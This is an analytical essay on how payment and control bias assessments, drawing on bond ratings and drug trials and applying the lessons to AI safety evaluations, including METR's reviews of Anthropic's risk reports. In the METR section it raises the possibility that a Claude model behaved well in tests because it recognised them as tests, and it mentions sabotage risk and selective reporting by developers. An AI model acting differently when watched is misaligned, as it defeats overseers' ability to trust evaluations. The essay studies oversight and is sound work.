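In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout that period, while S&P charged investors until it switched four years after Moody's. Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterward, they rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it should have moved both agencies' ratings.

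S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974. The effect was small and appeared only in bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had decided to copy Moody's, its ratings should have risen more widely.

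This is the best evidence that payment itself moved ratings. It doesn't show that the new ratings were worse, because S&P might have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for this more favorable reading, on the grounds that a contract gives the issuer a channel for sharing private information with the agency, which should make the rating more accurate. The paper finds that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits, and that these agencies became relatively better at predicting default after the switch. A fee may make an agency favor the issuer and also give the agency better information. The comparison with Moody's can't fully separate these effects, since the issuers that paid most may also have shared most.

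### Fitch competes for the same issuers

Becker and Milbourn studied what happened when Fitch, a third issuer-paid agency, took business from Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether Moody's and S&P's ratings changed most where Fitch gained the most share.

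When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, firms' ratings were 0.19 notches higher on average, equivalent to about one firm in five moving up a notch. Comparing each firm with itself over time and adjusting for its finances reduced this to about one in nine. The ratings also became worse at separating safe firms from risky ones. Where Fitch had a small share, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

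Becker and Milbourn think that competition gave agencies less reason to protect their reputations, because it reduced the future profits they could expect from a good one. They doubt that issuers shopping for favourable ratings explains the result, because Moody's and S&P rated essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer agreed to pay. However, *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* finds that new corporate bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to favour the issuer. Issuers often delayed the less favourable ratings until after the sale.

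All three agencies charged issuers, so the Fitch study measures the effect of competition when issuers pay and doesn't show what would have happened if investors had paid. Fitch also didn't expand at random. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its market share and an industry's profits or demand for debt, but something they didn't measure could have affected both Fitch's growth and the ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question for this reason in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* The claim that competition from Fitch affected ratings is less secure than the causal claim about S&P's switch.

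### Collateralised debt obligations

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first, so the top one can be rated AAA even when the pool contains risky loans. The bank arranging the deal wants as much of the CDO as possible to be rated AAA.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often approved a larger AAA share than its own model supported. In a 2009 working version, they report that 84% of the adjustments were upward and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The increases were largest for the fifth of deals where the model supported the least AAA. For those deals, the model supported 42.6% on average and the agency approved 69.4%. The agency added almost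 nothing to the fifth where the model supported the most.

An analyst can have good reasons to overrule a model, such as insurance on the deal or an experienced manager. Griffin and Tang found that neither explained the adjustments. The deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which makes superior judgement an unlikely explanation. The study shows that analysts used their discretion generously, but it doesn't show that the fee caused this, because issuers paid for all of the ratings and there was no investor-paid group for comparison.

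A companion study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011), tested the effect of incentives more directly by comparing two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives. One rated new deals and the other monitored them afterwards. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions, and deals that received them were more likely to be downgraded. The agency's overall competence can't explain this difference, but the departments may have differed in more than their incentives.

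Researchers disagree about how the arrangers got these ratings. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that Moody's and S&P often made different assumptions about a CDO yet approved AAA tranches of the same size, and that each adjusted its result upward when its competitor was more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both agencies were more likely to default than those rated by only one, which shopping alone wouldn't predict. *The Credit Rating Crisis* finds that tranches with only one rating, especially from S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests shopping. Both findings could be right, since one concerns defaults and the other early downgrades.

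### Agencies that investors pay

If issuer payment is the problem, agencies that investors pay should do better. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to reflect default risk, even when the comparison accounted for Moody's reluctance to change ratings often. Rapid Ratings also ranked borrowers by risk more accurately. But the two firms also use different methods, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from who pays.

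Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality ...*, avoided part of this problem by comparing S&P's ratings of firms before and after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began covering them. Egan-Jones began covering different firms at different times. Once it covered a firm, S&P's ratings of that firm responded more to changes in credit risk. However, Egan-Jones may have picked firms that were already attracting attention, and that attention could have improved S&P's ratings anyway.

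Xia found the opposite of what Becker and Milbourn found for Fitch. A plausible reason is that Fitch could win issuers from S&P by being lenient, whereas Egan-Jones could win investors by showing that S&P was too lenient. If so, the effect of a new assessor depends on whose business it competes for.

More recent evidence is less favorable to investor payment. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

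Investors also have a stake in ratings, since someone who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating and someone betting against it benefits from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports at least three occasions on which Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones, learned which way a client had bet.

### Other explanations for 2008

*The Credit Rating Crisis* reports that more than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 affected securities that had been rated AAA. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025). This doesn't show that issuer payment caused most of the damage.

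One rival explanation is that the models were poor, particularly at estimating how often loans default together. Suppose a pool holds two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if both default. The chance of that is 1% if the loans are independent and 10% if they always default together. An analyst who estimated each loan's risk correctly could still be wrong about the tranche by a factor of ten. When house prices fell across the United States, mortgages that had looked independent defaulted together. S&P's president told Congress that virtually no one had anticipated what happened. Griffin and Tang also list lax lending and fraud, which made the loans look safer than they were.

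These errors would have produced bad ratings under any payment model. They don't explain why an agency would go beyond what its own optimistic model supported, or why it did so most for the weakest deals.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, points out that S&P kept its ratings of subprime mortgage securities too high even when there was little new business in them. Since S&P had few fees left to win, Lucas blames weak analysis and the use of ratings in regulation. This counts against the simple view that agencies sold each grade for a fee. But an agency may also be slow to downgrade because that means admitting an earlier mistake. Moore and colleagues described this kind of gradual commitment in auditors.

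Regulation could have weakened the demand for accurate ratings. If a rule lets a bank hold less capital against AAA securities, the bank benefits from an AAA rating even when it doubts the rating's accuracy. The issuer and the bank then both want a high rating, and neither has much reason to pay for a strict one.

Comparisons between types of bond suggest that revenue influenced ratings. Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010, in which structured products such as CDOs got more generous ratings than corporate bonds, which in turn got more generous ratings than government debt. According to a summary from the Review of Finance, ratings were most optimistic where agencies earned most. But structured products were also newer and harder to model, so revenue and difficulty rose together. Payment probably biased ratings upward,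 while bad models and falling house prices made the errors so large.

### Private ratings in 2025 and 2026

Issuers kept paying for ratings after the crisis, although European rules made some of them change agencies and an American plan, later abandoned, would have assigned agencies to them. The debate is now about private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other firms outside the banking system. American life insurers hold a lot of private credit, and they need less capital for loans with better ratings. Many of these ratings are private, so only the issuer and selected investors see them.

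The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators, compared private ratings with grades from its own valuation office. The private ratings averaged 2.74 notches higher, with a gap of 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. In 2023, 109 securities moved from the office's grade to a private rating. Of these, 80% received a higher rating and 4% a lower one. These figures appear in Financial Times articles that Scope Ratings (2026), a competing agency, sent to the European regulator.

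Those 109 securities were not a representative sample, because insurers had the most reason to buy a second opinion when they thought the first was too low. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) called the study statistically unsound and accused Fitch of misleading people by relying on it. The NAIC withdrew the study for more editorial work.

A 2026 Columbia University study provides a better test because it compares ratings with losses instead of with another rater's opinion. According to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026), private ratings were two to three notches higher than public ratings with the same risk of loss. A private BBB was about as likely to lose money as a public BB+ or BB, both of which are below investment grade. Loss rates were under 1%, and the years studied were fairly calm. KBRA disputes the findings, according to Insurance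 Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. Even if the gap is real, it could come from secrecy or the kinds of companies that borrow privately, as well as from issuers paying for their ratings.

Egan-Jones, now at the centre of the dispute, issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts (Stenlund, 2026, *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*). In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether it could "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". Egan-Jones replied that its independence is assured because investors provide most of its income. That defence works if the investor wants to know the risk, but an insurer that needs less capital when a rating is high has much the same interest as the issuer. Changing who pays therefore achieves little unless the new payer wants an accurate rating.

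On April 16, 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) asked for evidence on credit ratings that the public can't see. ESMA's *Call for Evidence On the restricted subscription and private credit ratings* (2026) explains that EU rules don't cover private ratings, which go only to the person who ordered them. That person may share them in confidence with up to 150 others. Restricted subscription ratings go to selected subscribers but can still count for regulatory purposes. ESMA asked whether these ratings allow cherry-picking, and how often issuers obtain them from more than one agency. The LMA (2026) and another lenders' association replied that issuers need confidentiality for sensitive information. AI developers give a similar reason for redactions.

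### How closely AI assessment resembles bond rating

AI developers choose assessors much as debt issuers chose rating agencies. Griffin and Tang note that the banks arranging CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. An AI developer can likewise run an assessor's published tests before inviting the assessor in. Corporate bond issuers had less control, because Moody's and S&P would rate them from public accounts without being asked. AI assessors can test a model uninvited only after it is available, so before release, AI assessment is closer to the CDO market than to the corporate bond market.

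Payment arrangements are partly better in AI than in bond ratings. METR and Transluce have assessed models without a fee, and developers can share private information without paying anyone. AI evaluators may therefore be able to get the information that issuer payment is said to provide without the conflict of interest it creates. But developers run most of the published evaluations themselves, as if companies rated most of their own bonds.

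A big rating agency has enough corporate clients to risk offending one, but an AI assessor has too few. If the Fitch and Egan-Jones results carry over to AI, more assessors competing for developers' invitations could make assessments worse, while assessors who answer to the public or to insurers could make them better.

Bias is also harder to detect in AI assessments because there are so few of them. Becker and Milbourn used about 1.1 million bond ratings to calculate Fitch's market share, whereas METR lists fifteen evaluation reports. If funding shifted AI assessments by as little as it shifted S&P's ratings in 1974, the shift would be undetectable in so few reports.

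A bond default is public and has a date, so ratings can be checked against outcomes, although Becker and Milbourn point out that agencies first rate many bonds ten or even twenty years before they mature. Some claims about AI can be checked sooner. If an assessor reports that a model can't do something, users may prove otherwise within days of the model's release, and a dated forecast can be checked when its date arrives. But there may never be a useful test of a claim that catastrophe is unlikely. Investors who suspect that a rating is too favorable can demand a higher yield, while the people an AI accident would hurt have no similar way to respond.

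Regulation is currently AI's clearest advantage over credit ratings. A high bond rating brings automatic legal benefits, while the Illinois law requires developers to have an audit but doesn't reward a particular grade. That advantage would shrink if a law let developers release a model once any approved assessor had passed it. In its policy for insurers, the NAIC has treated an AAA from one recognised agency as equal to an AAA from any other, which gives insurers a strong reason to seek out the most generous agency.

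## What happened when companies paid for research on their own products

Drug companies pay for most trials of their own drugs, but governments, universities and rival companies test the same drugs too. Researchers can therefore compare company-funded trials with others, a comparison that most of the credit rating studies lacked. *Epistemic Corruption* counts hundreds of published studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s, many of which make this comparison.

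The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network of medical reviewers. It pools 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials in total. Studies sponsored by a manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results for the product and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results and conclusions, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67 favourable conclusions.

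Lundh and colleagues also looked at whether company studies were less careful. Reviewers normally check whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, and how many patients dropped out. Company studies did as well as the others on these checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The checks test whether a trial answered its question fairly, so they can't reveal that the company chose an easy question or left another trial unpublished.

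There is much less evidence on side effects. Only four papers compared them, and the plausible range for the resulting ratio is 0.64 to 2.93. This limits how well the review applies to AI, because a safety evaluation is more like a search for side effects than a test of whether a drug works.

The ratios also compare different products, so they don't show that the money caused the difference. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen, Lundh and colleagues, 2023) drew on studies that compare similar trials. It found no statistically significant effect of company funding across 2,725 trials. But in the studies that assessed how much influence the funder might have had, trials at high risk of influence exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average. For example, if other trials found that a drug cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%,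 these trials would find a cut of about 30%.

The team had planned this split in advance but still asked for confirmation because the results differed from earlier findings. If the results are confirmed, control over a study matters more than who funds it. An AI assessor that takes no fee but lets the developer limit its tests and edit its report could then be more exposed to bias than one that takes a fee but keeps control of both.

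Other estimates vary. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled 4,936 trials for *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. Their preliminary estimate, from about a fifth of the data, was that company-funded trials exaggerated intervention effects by 10%. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and effect size in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, so it could easily have missed one.

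### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, came closer to isolating the effect of sponsorship by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs. For example, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of fourteen trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of those trials, but in only one of the three that had other funding.

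Oostrom measured how far each drug outperformed the alternative in the same trial, then compared that lead between sponsored and unsponsored trials. In trials involving the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, against 31% on a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. If the trials were otherwise equivalent, sponsorship added 14 points to paroxetine's apparent advantage.

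Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, sponsorship increased a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of being found significantly better than the alternatives by 10 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 24%.

Companies tend to run their trials early, when a lucky result can help win approval, and this might explain why a drug looks better in its maker's trials. When Oostrom used only trials published after approval, the effect fell slightly, to 0.15. Giving more weight to trials with more patients reduced it to 0.10. The effect for antipsychotics alone was smaller and could have been due to chance, so the evidence comes mainly from antidepressants. Doctors or psychologists score depression by observing the patient, which leaves more room for judgement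 than a laboratory test does.

The effect was larger, at 0.25, when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials. This makes sense if each company favours its own drug, because two companies' results would then be biased in opposite directions and differ more than a company's results and a neutral party's.

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) found a similar pattern in 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. Among the 95 trials with industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the main drug under test were about 20 times as high when its maker paid as when another company did. The estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 4 to 93. But the researchers found no significant difference between the industry-funded trials as a group and the other trials,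 probably because rival sponsors' biases cancelled out.

A study of AI assessments could miss funding bias in the same way if it recorded whether industry paid but not what the payer stood to gain. For example, money from Anthropic might push an assessment of Claude and an assessment of a rival's model in opposite directions.

### Trials that stay out of the journals

A drug company can decide not to publish a disappointing trial, but to get a new drug approved, it must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Researchers can therefore use the FDA's files to check what is missing from the journals.

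*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared FDA files with published results for sixteen antidepressants. For the twelve older drugs, the files contained 74 trials. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA judged 38 of them positive, and that all but one of those 38 were published in a journal. Of the other 36, only 11% were published with conclusions that agreed with the FDA's. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found that using the FDA's data instead of the published data lowered the estimated benefit of every drug, by between 10% and 41%.

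Vilazodone, one of the four newer drugs, had two positive trials and five negative ones in the FDA's files. Only the positive ones appeared in journals, so a doctor who read every published trial would have found no negative results. Two trials of desvenlafaxine, another newer drug, were published as significant although the FDA considered them not significant.

The FDA comparison shows that publication depended on results, but it can't show how independent researchers would have behaved. In Oostrom's data, when a drug's maker was involved, trials in which the drug did well were more likely to be published. In trial arms without the maker's involvement, the result made little difference to publication.

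How much of the 0.17 this explains depends on how many trials are missing. Oostrom worked out three answers:

| Assumption about missing trials | Share of the sponsorship effect explained |
|---|---|
| The known unpublished trials are the only ones | about 20% |
| Each known unpublished trial stands for four | about 50% |
| Every trial in the data, published or not, stands for four, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones | about 90% |

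The multiple of four comes from a public registry. Only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials registered there between 2006 and 2010 had results in Oostrom's data. The 90% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the missing trials resemble the few unpublished ones that researchers have found. Oostrom calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the estimates have large margins of error. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients enrolled explained only about 4% of the effect, but that estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a larger role for trial design.

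If the higher estimates are right, most published trials could be accurate and the literature would still be biased. Readers would need to know how many trials the company had run, since reading each published trial more carefully wouldn't help much.

### Weak comparisons, convenient outcomes and strong conclusions

A company can also make its drug look good by testing it against a weak alternative or, in the most extreme case, against a placebo when doctors already have a treatment that works. The 0.17 figure doesn't include the effect of this choice, because Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs. In a separate analysis, Oostrom found that sponsors did test their drugs against worse competitors.

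An AI developer faces a similar choice when it measures how much a model would help an attacker. It can compare people using the new model with people using a web search, or with people using last year's model. If last year's model was already dangerous, the second comparison could make the new model look harmless.

In 189 of the 192 statin trials, researchers measured only a surrogate outcome, such as cholesterol, instead of heart attacks or deaths. This was too common to explain why different sponsors got different results, but it shows that a whole field can settle on what is easy to measure. AI evaluators do something similar when they use exam questions about biology to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

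Researchers can also choose which outcome to report after seeing the data. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure. If researchers try ten unrelated measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look like a success, and they can then write the paper about that one.

Finally, authors can draw a stronger conclusion than their data support. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in company studies as in other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, for example, found larger effects in animal studies without industry money, yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of the 28 others. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

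People who write review articles have even more freedom, because they decide which studies to believe. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 16 to 477, but even 16 would be a very large difference.

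Tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous, much as some forensic experts lean towards one side before anyone hires them. The odds ratio of 88 therefore doesn't measure how much the funding changed scientists' views. Either way, the effect was the same for people who read only the industry's reviews. A developer's risk report is closer to one of these reviews than to a drug trial, because the developer, like a reviewer, decides how much weight to give each study.

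### Registering the plan first

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. The registry entry describes the trial's design and its primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the trial succeeded. Because the entry is public, it is harder to hide a trial or switch its primary outcome later.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the earlier ones.

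Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had not put a primary outcome on record, they might have presented those results as the main finding, and the success rate might have looked similar to the rate before 2000. Unpublished trials are unlikely to explain the drop, because researchers publish nearly all NHLBI trials of this size.

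This comparison is weak evidence about the effects of funding. The same public agency was the main funder before and after, and industry's share in a trial was unrelated to its result. Of the 25 later trials, 23 received some industry money or free drugs, and 21 of those 23 found no significant effect. If anything, the study suggests that publicly funded researchers also pick flattering outcomes when they can.

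It also doesn't prove that registration caused the change, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the agency had become more involved in designing the trials.

Two other comparisons point the same way. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations up to 2005 to about 0.07 afterwards. Turner and colleagues found that journals exaggerated the benefit of newer antidepressants half as much as that of older ones, and published 47% of the newer drugs' negative trials in agreement with the FDA's verdict. A 2007 US law also required researchers to report results, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of registration.

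Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will see its results. Oostrom cites an estimate that fewer than half of researchers complied with the 2007 law's reporting rules, and as of 2020 the government had not fined anyone. Outsiders can still use a registry to count the trials with missing results, which is how Oostrom arrived at the multiple of four.

### The defence of company funding

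*Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt, 2024) argues against giving a trial a lower rating just because a company paid for it. Companies have more money than academics to spend on careful procedures, and they expect regulators to inspect the work. Lima and colleagues accept that industry studies report positive results disproportionately often. They blame unsuitable comparisons, overenthusiastic interpretation and unpublished trials, and advise readers to look for those problems directly.

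Companies might also get better results because they test better products. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so a firm has good reason to drop a drug that looks unlikely to work. A public agency may prefer to fund a trial when experts can't predict the result. Oostrom found that companies did choose more effective drugs to test, so part of the raw gap in Cochrane's review probably reflects that choice rather than bias.

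This defence can't explain why results still differ depending on who pays when trials compare the same two drugs, such as Prozac and Effexor. A company could still run a better trial, for instance by recruiting patients who are more likely to take their pills, and Oostrom couldn't measure every difference of this kind. But better execution wouldn't explain why companies' disappointing trials were less likely to be published in a journal.

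The argument that nobody else would pay for the research is much stronger. Industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and only 54 of the 509 published trials Oostrom studied had no sponsored drug. Banning company money would remove most of the evidence along with the bias. Oostrom takes no position on whether society would be better off with different funders. If unpublished trials cause most of the problem, requiring companies to report every trial would fix much of it while keeping their funding.

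AI developers can make the same argument, since few others could afford to replace the evaluations they run. They can less easily claim to test only promising products, because a developer has to assess the model it wants to sell whether or not it expects the model to be safe.

### Registered and unpublished evaluations in AI

An AI developer could do the equivalent of registering a trial by filing its evaluation plan with an outside body before testing began. In the earlier example, a model raised amateurs' success rate at hacking from 30% to 45%. In a plan for that test, the developer would specify the model version, the tools and number of attempts allowed, the comparison group, and how large an increase would require stronger safeguards. If the developer had set the limit at 10 percentage points, it couldn't decide afterwards that a 15-point increase was only "some uplift".

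The plan could stay private at first, because published test questions could end up in the model's training data and some would be useful to criminals. The outside body could later release a dated copy, with dangerous details removed, which would be enough to show whether anyone had changed the threshold.

An AI developer might leave a worrying test out of the system card, keep an outside report private, or report only the lowest of several scores. Each of these is similar to leaving a trial unpublished. Redacting part of a finding is more like publishing a trial without its primary outcome.

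Registration would be harder to apply to AI than to drugs. A drug trial has a clear beginning and enrols patients, whereas a developer can rerun a test overnight on dozens of unfinished versions of a model. Registering every run would make the important ones hard to find, but letting the developer choose which runs to register would again allow selective reporting. One compromise would be to register every test that informs a release decision and every test by an outside assessor. Assessors would also need freedom to follow up unexpected findings, and could report those results separately, as medical researchers do with unplanned analyses.

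Someone outside the developer would also need a complete list of the tests. Turner and colleagues could identify the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA had records of them. System cards can't serve as that list, because developers choose what goes into them.

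## What the record shows about AI safety evaluations

No published study appears to have cleanly tested AI safety evaluations for funding bias. In a clean test, many assessors would answer the same question about the same model. They would have equal skill, access, time and freedom to publish, and would differ only in who paid them.

Researchers could test inexpensively whether AI evaluators favor whoever hires them by copying Murrie's experiment on forensic experts. They would give evaluators identical files of test results, tell half of them that the developer had hired them and half that a regulator had, and ask each one how dangerous the model was. With 44 evaluators, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.85 standard deviations, the largest that Murrie's team found. To detect a gap of 0.17, the size of the sponsorship effect in the drug trials Oostrom studied, they would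 need almost 1,100 evaluators, and it would be hard to find that many qualified people.

The closest evidence comes from outsiders who check developers' existing claims. These checks can show whether the claims tend to favour the developers, but they can't isolate the effect of a fee, because developers and outsiders also differ in what they know, when they write and what they worry about. The table covers five checks, four by METR and one by Epoch AI.

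| Date of check | Developer's claim | Outside finding | Payment | Redaction right or other control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI: its o3 model solves about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Epoch AI: the released o3 solves about 10% | OpenAI paid for the problems | Epoch's contract kept OpenAI's funding secret at first |
| March 2026 | Anthropic: the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | METR agrees, but finds several supporting claims weak | No fee | Anthropic redacted its public report, but METR read all of it |
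| May 2026 | Anthropic: the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but agrees on other evidence | No fee | METR used some material that the public couldn't see |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: the risk from automated research was low for its July models | METR agrees, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold | No fee | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
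| November 2026 | Anthropic: AI doesn't yet make its research twice as fast | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | No fee, but free tokens | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR agreed that March, as it had in October 2025 with a similar claim about earlier models, but it thought several steps in the argument needed more analysis and experiments. The model might have behaved well in tests because it could tell they were tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

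METR was harsher in May about another part of Anthropic's case, which concerned whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. METR accepted it because its own tests and other evidence indicated that the model couldn't do R&D in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one.

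On both occasions, METR's agreement depended partly on events after the release. Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, so the agreement is reassuring about the model but not about the decision.

METR preserved its criticism when Anthropic revised its reports. Each time, it published one review of the report it originally received and another that accounted for Anthropic's changes, and told readers to rely on the first review. If METR had reviewed only the corrected version, readers might never have learned that Anthropic's original argument was weak.

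Anthropic published its next risk report in August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) endorsed the company's view that the models it had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating, but its main objections implied more risk than Anthropic had described. If each review's objections were equally likely to point either way, all three would point towards more risk one time in eight. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic tends to understate risk, because the reviews involve one assessor and one developer, and anyone checking an argument that risk is low will look for overlooked dangers.

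### Just under two, or about two

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, describes Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's models cross it when the company's overall progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote this rule itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI R&D among the policy changes since the previous report.

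In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

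METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.3. The choice of wording also mattered for Anthropic because the threshold was two.

Anthropic had an honest reason for its wording, since it believed its estimate was probably too high. But readers of the public sentence couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two. This is an example of a developer choosing the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions, but this is only one sentence, and a company with no stake in the answer might have written it too.

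METR then made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

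Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. An assessor who wanted to please Anthropic or alarm the public could have chosen a defensible estimate that served that aim.

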